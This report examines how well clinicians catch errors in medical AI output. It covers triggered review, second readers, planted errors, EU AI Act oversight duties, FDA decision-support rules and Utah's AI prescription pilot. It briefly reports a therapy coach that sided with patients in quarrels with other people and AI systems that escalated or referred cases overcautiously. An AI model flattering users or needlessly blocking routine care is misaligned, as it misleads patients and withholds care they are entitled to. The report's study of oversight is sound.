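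Warnings should probably state the error rate, since that wording worked better than the accuracy rate. The benchmark cue in the Lahore nudge trial used accuracy, so a version based on errors might have had a larger effect. However, Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which both figures made people more critical, with no difference between them. Warnings can also make people reject good advice, and a message that appears on every screen will probably lose its effect.

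### Reviewing fewer cases more closely

The measures above try to make people better at checking. An organisation can also change which outputs people check. In triggered review, software or a fixed rule sends a case to a person when the risk seems high or two opinions disagree.

Grow Therapy uses this approach for its AI coach, which talks to patients between therapy sessions. As Scult and colleagues describe, a separate language model screens each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If it detects a serious risk, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the patient's therapist, who decides whether the patient may continue. Another model scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians then read the safety events, give extra attention to low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and check a random sample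 of the rest.

From their reading, the clinicians noticed that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach tended to take the patient's side in quarrels with other people. A clinician who approved replies one at a time might have missed this, because agreeing with a patient once is not obviously a mistake.

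Reading all 352,649 conversations would have taken clinicians about 29,000 hours at five minutes each. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to prefer triggered review, and three of the paper's five authors work for it. The paper describes how the system operates. It does not report an experiment or show that patients were safer than if clinicians had read every conversation.

Whether triggered review catches more depends on how many errors the trigger finds. If the trigger flags a share *t* of the errors and reviewers miss a share *m* of those, the total share missed is

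(1 − *t*) + *t* × *m*

Suppose clinicians miss 40% of errors when they read everything and only 10% when they read a short list of flagged cases. Triggered review then catches more errors only if the trigger flags more than two-thirds of them. If it flags half, 55% of errors get through, even though reviewers catch 90% of those in the flagged cases. Only the random sample can reveal a poor trigger, and it has the same statistical limits as quality-control sampling in drug safety.

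Xu and colleagues also suggest getting a second human opinion whenever the AI substantially changes a clinician's first answer. Everett's figures give some idea of the workload. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12. A second person would have had to review at least those 64 cases to find the 12 that got worse. That is about one in five, a much higher rate than reviewing cases at random would give.

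Reviewers' corrections can also improve the AI, as the change to Grow Therapy's threshold shows. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose training clinical AI on doctors' overrides, but only after working out the reasons for them. If 35 of 50 doctors decline to start a recommended heart drug because they lack experience with it, a model trained on the raw overrides would stop recommending a correct treatment. The researchers work for a company, Altitude, and have not yet reported whether their method works.

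### Independent second readers

A second reader can catch errors the first one missed, provided the two judge separately. If two doctors each missed two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did, and their misses were unrelated, 44% of the errors would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because an error that is hard for one doctor to spot is usually hard for another.

Evans's study gives some reason to think that a second reader would help, because each cancer that radiologists had missed in the clinic was found by at least one laboratory reader. But cancer was common among the laboratory cases, and in the clinic it would be as rare for a second reader as for the first.

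A doctor and an AI can also read each case independently, with a second doctor deciding when they disagree. Unlike a traffic light based on three models, this arrangement uses the differences between human and machine mistakes. In the invented example from Amoei and colleagues, the second doctor would see the 140 of 1,000 cases in which only the first doctor or only the model is wrong. If she resolved all of these correctly, the error rate would be 1.5%, compared with 9.5% for the first doctor alone and 7.5% for the model alone. The 15 cases that both got wrong would still get through if the first doctor and the model gave the same wrong answer.

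This approach takes extra staff time because the first doctor must diagnose every case without seeing the AI's answer, and the second must examine another 14%. A second human reader may not always be worth that time. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers than two radiologists did, with less work.

### Planted errors in live work

A hospital could insert known errors into the AI output that its clinicians review, then tell them which they missed. Evans's team showed with its added mammograms that something similar is feasible, but did not test whether the practice reduces misses.

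Planting errors among the outputs might help reviewers catch real ones, because it makes errors less rare. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and the hospital adds 1,000 outputs with planted errors. The share of outputs with errors rises from 1% to 10%. If reviewers missed errors at the rates in Wolfe's laboratory experiment, they would miss 16 of the AI's real errors instead of 30, but they would have 10% more outputs to review.

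Reviewers would probably also raise more false alarms. If they wrongly changed an extra 0.5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, they would introduce about 50 new errors while preventing 14. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error does several times as much harm as a false alarm.

A better reason to plant errors is to measure how often clinicians miss them, which the hospital cannot learn from its ordinary records. It could then compare the miss rate with and without a traffic light, or before and after a change of model. A reasonable estimate needs about 90 planted errors, which the hospital could spread over a year.

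The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. The software must also remove each planted error before anybody acts on it, even if the reviewer approves it, because a forgotten test overdose could kill someone.

### Limits on cases per hour

A limit on how many cases a person may review in an hour guarantees time to check each one. With a limit of 30 an hour, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 10,000 hours instead of about 100, which would have required about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Denying claims unread would have been much less profitable, though doctors could still have approved each denial in a second and waited until they were allowed to review the next.

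A limit helps a clinician who wants to read carefully and can't, but it does little for one who expects to find nothing. Evans's radiologists, for example, missed many of the added cancers even though they could take as long as they liked.

The clinicians in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on each written case. If a hospital cites such a trial to justify a review process but gives its doctors one minute per case, it has changed a condition that the result may have depended on.

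### Ranking the measures by evidence

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the experimental evidence that they help people reject wrong AI advice. A low rank means this evidence is weak, not that the measure has been shown to fail.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence on wrong advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic light with accuracy cue | One randomised trial in doctors with planted errors; better overall scores | False reassurance if the models share an error |
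| 2 | Warning about errors | Three experiments with non-experts on an artificial task; partial protection | Rejection of good advice |
| 3 | Choice of explanation format | Randomised studies in doctors and lay people; mixed results | More persuasive errors, reading time |
| 4 | Answering before seeing the AI | Several experiments; little or no benefit | Most of the time saved |
| 5 | Independent second readers | Indirect evidence from mammography, supported by arithmetic | Staff time |
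| 6 | Planted errors in live work | Feasible in one clinic; effect on misses unknown | Extra reading, false alarms |
| 7 | Triggered review | One company's account of its own system | Errors that the trigger misses |
| 8 | Limits on cases per hour | Reasoning only | Staff time |

Researchers can test a traffic light or a warning in an hour with volunteers, while a fair test of second readers or planted errors takes months of ordinary work. The ranking therefore partly reflects how easy each measure is to study. Planted errors deserve more attention than their rank suggests, because hospitals can use them to check whether the other measures work for their own clinicians.

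## What do laws and regulators expect of the human reviewer?

Rules on medical AI usually require a qualified person who can check the output, but seldom require evidence that this person catches errors. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", but sets no limit on how many errors they may miss. In the US, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check its recommendations. Utah is testing an approach in which doctors review a set number of AI prescription renewals and then leave most of the rest to the software.

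### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, normally the developer, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses.

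*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a preprint on enforcing human oversight, notes that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system but doesn't require that person to be present. An on-the-loop arrangement could therefore comply if it suited the level of risk. The preprint also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians checked MRI scans for a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. According to the preprint, Article 14 anticipates this kind of failure but cannot prevent it.

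Awareness is a weak requirement, since a provider could try to meet it with a warning in the manual. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings removed only part of the harm from flawed advice. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider cannot decide how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist.

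Article 14 names over-reliance on AI but not the opposite mistake, which the radiologists in Agarwal's study made when they gave good predictions too little weight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards of effective oversight. Under the first and lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. Under the second, the person also detects its errors. Under the third, the person corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that the two together do better than either alone. Article 14's stop button serves the first standard, and the power to override serves the second. A reviewer could have every power the article lists and still fail the third standard by often overriding correct output.

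The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no such rule for a diagnosis, and even for biometric matches it doesn't specify how well people must check.

### The hospital's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of a "deployer", such as a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents and keep the system's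 logs for at least six months.

Article 26 lets a hospital organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the software, then give her too many scans to check properly. She might argue that she lacked the "necessary support", but the article sets no minimum time per case.

The logs could help a hospital investigate an error, but they don't contain the right answers needed to calculate a miss rate. A hospital that spread planted errors over a year would also have to keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum. Incident reports seldom reveal that a reviewer approved a mistake.

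*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector using a checklist might ask whether the system has a stop button, whether the manual mentions automation bias and whether the hospital has named a trained overseer. The hospital could pass even if that person approved everything without reading it. In an experiment, the inspector could plant errors and count how many the overseer caught.

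Regulators could cite the word "effectively" in Article 14 to ask for the second kind of evidence, but the article does not clearly require it. Much may depend on the technical standards that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission must now ask European standards bodies for standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law. Those standards could include a test of reviewers. The EU already requires social media platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require hospitals to measure how often their reviewers miss errors.

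### When the EU rules apply

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

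Medical devices belong to the second group. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. This covers the vast majority of AI devices, including most diagnostic imaging and decision support software. The European Parliament proposed removing medical devices from this part of the Act, but the final agreement kept them in. Only machinery left the high-risk regime, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

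The 2028 rules could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed reforming medical device law so that the AI Act would apply to devices only to a limited extent. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Software that sorts side-effect reports for a drug company is probably not a medical device, so it would not be classed as high-risk on that basis.

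The European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU AI Act state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. A developer therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a doctor will check the output. US law treats the reviewer quite differently.

### The US test for decision support

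In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page explains. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
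3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to one.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms or head scans fails the first criterion, however carefully a radiologist checks its output. The fourth criterion matters for software that works from records and text. For example, an exempt program might recommend treatments for kidney failure by applying published guidelines to a patient's diagnosis and test results. The doctor could look up the guideline, compare it with the results and disagree.

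The statutory test depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, not on how often doctors review the basis for its recommendations or whether they notice when that basis is wrong. In its guidance, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, data, method and test results in plain language, and that the output flag missing or unexpected patient data. Developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but such a test could show that doctors understand a recommendation without showing that they would reject a bad one.

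The agency's examples include drug-interaction alerts, which can qualify for the exemption if they meet all four criteria, even though doctors override most of these alerts.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision with another on 29 January. The table compares the 2022 text with the 29 January revision.

| Subject | 2022 | January 2026 |
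|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Mainly under the third criterion | Under the fourth criterion |
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion; may make automation bias more likely | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate; the remark about bias is gone |
| Risk scores | Fail the third criterion | FDA tolerates some, such as a score for future heart trouble, but not for the next 24 hours |
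| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth criterion |
| Usability testing | Developers may need it in some cases | Unchanged |

The FDA has kept its definition of automation bias and still considers the bias worse in urgent situations, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and notes that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as "time-critical".

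Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the concern about automation bias controversial, because doctors routinely make urgent decisions and the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support it. Cooley is a law firm that advises software developers, but it is right that this article is weak support. The FDA could now cite experiments with doctors, such as Jabbour's.

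Those experiments also cast doubt on the exemption itself. The FDA's reasoning implies that doctors with enough time and information will form their own judgement. Too little time can prevent a proper review, but Evans's radiologists missed many cancers even without a time limit, and explanations did little to help Jabbour's participants reject biased predictions.

The FDA's looser position on single recommendations may do less harm than it seems to, because the evidence does not support a general rule that a list is safer. In Spitzer's study, a list of diagnoses misled radiologists more often than a single diagnosis did, but people in the German experiment on illegal posts did better with several options.

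Language models remain a difficult case. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that software might use, and Covington notes that it does not address medical chatbots for clinicians.

### Medicines and missed safety reports

In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA jointly issued ten guiding principles for using AI throughout the life of a medicine. Bryant (2026), in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, presents them as part of a wider agreement among regulators on risk, governance and continued monitoring. Neither the principles nor the CIOMS report is legally binding, so they cannot by themselves compel a company to measure its reviewers' miss rate.

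Bryant, who works for the drug-safety software company ArisGlobal, suggests that companies could read the CIOMS report as allowing them to reduce manual review after 12 consecutive months of reliable results. This is not a formal rule, and he acknowledges that regulators would have to accept the idea.

A year of good results could mislead a company if its reviewers were becoming less attentive. Suppose the software makes 100 errors every month, and the share that reviewers miss rises from 40% to 80% over the year. The errors they record fall from 60 a month to 20, so the software appears to have improved. The company would then reduce review, even though recorded errors fell only because reviewers were missing more of them.

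The company that holds a medicine's marketing approval is legally required to report suspected reactions. It can't transfer that duty to a software supplier, so it remains responsible if a safety report goes missing. EU law also requires the company to name a qualified person who is responsible for how its drug-safety system works but does not have to approve every report. In an EMA presentation, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, Durand (2025) likewise calls for clearly defined roles and accountability.

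### Physicians who must decide on denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

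This requires the reviewer to do more than sign. A court would first have to decide whether the Cigna denials were based on medical necessity. If they were, the reported 1.2-second reviews would not meet the requirement.

The statute still specifies the steps of a review but not its results. A physician who read every file and agreed with the software every time could comply. The law also requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically, but it doesn't require a test of whether physicians can catch the software's errors. A regulator would need records of what the physician opened and for how long to enforce the duty to consider each case, and even those records would not show whether the decision was right.

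### Utah's prescription renewals

In a Utah pilot, AI made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The patient answers questions online, and the system either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. After that, the AI sends renewals in that class straight to the pharmacy, and doctors see only the cases it refers to them.

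State and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The US exemption for decision support would be of little help to a fully automatic renewal, because no professional would review the basis for the renewal.

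TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

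Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, and doctors would want more information on about 65 of them. If the system worked the same way without review, those 65 patients would get their medicine without the extra check. Some doctors may have been too careful, so fewer than 65 of the renewals may be dangerous. But these cases are still a reason not to treat 91% agreement as proof that review is unnecessary.

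The agreement rate also shows little about the reviewers, because they judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor would see a summary that looked complete and might well agree. A stronger test would have some doctors question the patient themselves without seeing the AI's recommendation, and would include cases where renewal was known to be unsafe.

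Even 250 perfect results would not rule out rare mistakes. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has about a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250. By the same approximation that applies to drug-safety samples, finding no errors in 250 renewals cannot rule out an error rate of about 1.2%, or 2% if the doctors miss 40% of errors. Utah does at least collect evidence before it reduces review, but that evidence concerns the AI, and its reliability depends on how well the doctors spot the AI's mistakes.

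Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, including for side effects and new drug interactions. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not start or change a treatment. This reply addresses the board's concern about the first phase, but not about the period after doctors stop reviewing every recommendation.

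### Who answers for an error that slips through?

Suppose a woman on a blood thinner has started taking a painkiller that interacts with it, and the renewal system does not ask her about it. The doctor reads a clear summary that doesn't mention the painkiller and approves the renewal, and she has a serious bleed. The doctor's name is on the decision, although he was not shown the fact he needed. Gaube and colleagues warn about giving doctors this kind of responsibility without the means to meet it.

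The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make such cases easier to resolve by adapting civil procedure to the problems of evidence that AI creates. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor is planned.

The doctor would not necessarily lose a negligence claim, which usually depends on whether he took reasonable care. He could argue that most colleagues taking reasonable care would have missed the same error, as most participants did with each error in Biro's experiment. If that defence succeeds, the patient may get no compensation unless the hospital or developer is liable.

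Defenders of clinician liability reply that someone must remain answerable. An injured patient needs a person who can explain what happened and an organisation that can pay. Doctors who faced no consequences would also have less reason to read what they approve. These are good reasons to hold somebody responsible, but they don't show that the reviewer should always be that person. Responsibility can stay with an organisation, as it does with the drug company's duty to report side effects.

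Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. But in a commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford researcher Michelle Mello argued that the company's contract with Utah is unclear about its accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The insurance is of limited use to a patient who can't establish that the company is liable.

Dividing liability according to what each party controls would be fairer. The doctor would be liable for errors that a colleague with the same information and time would normally catch. The hospital would be liable if it allowed too little time, and the developer if the software hid what the doctor needed to see. To apply that rule, a court would need to know how often reviewers with the same information and time catch that kind of error, but hospitals rarely have to collect that evidence.
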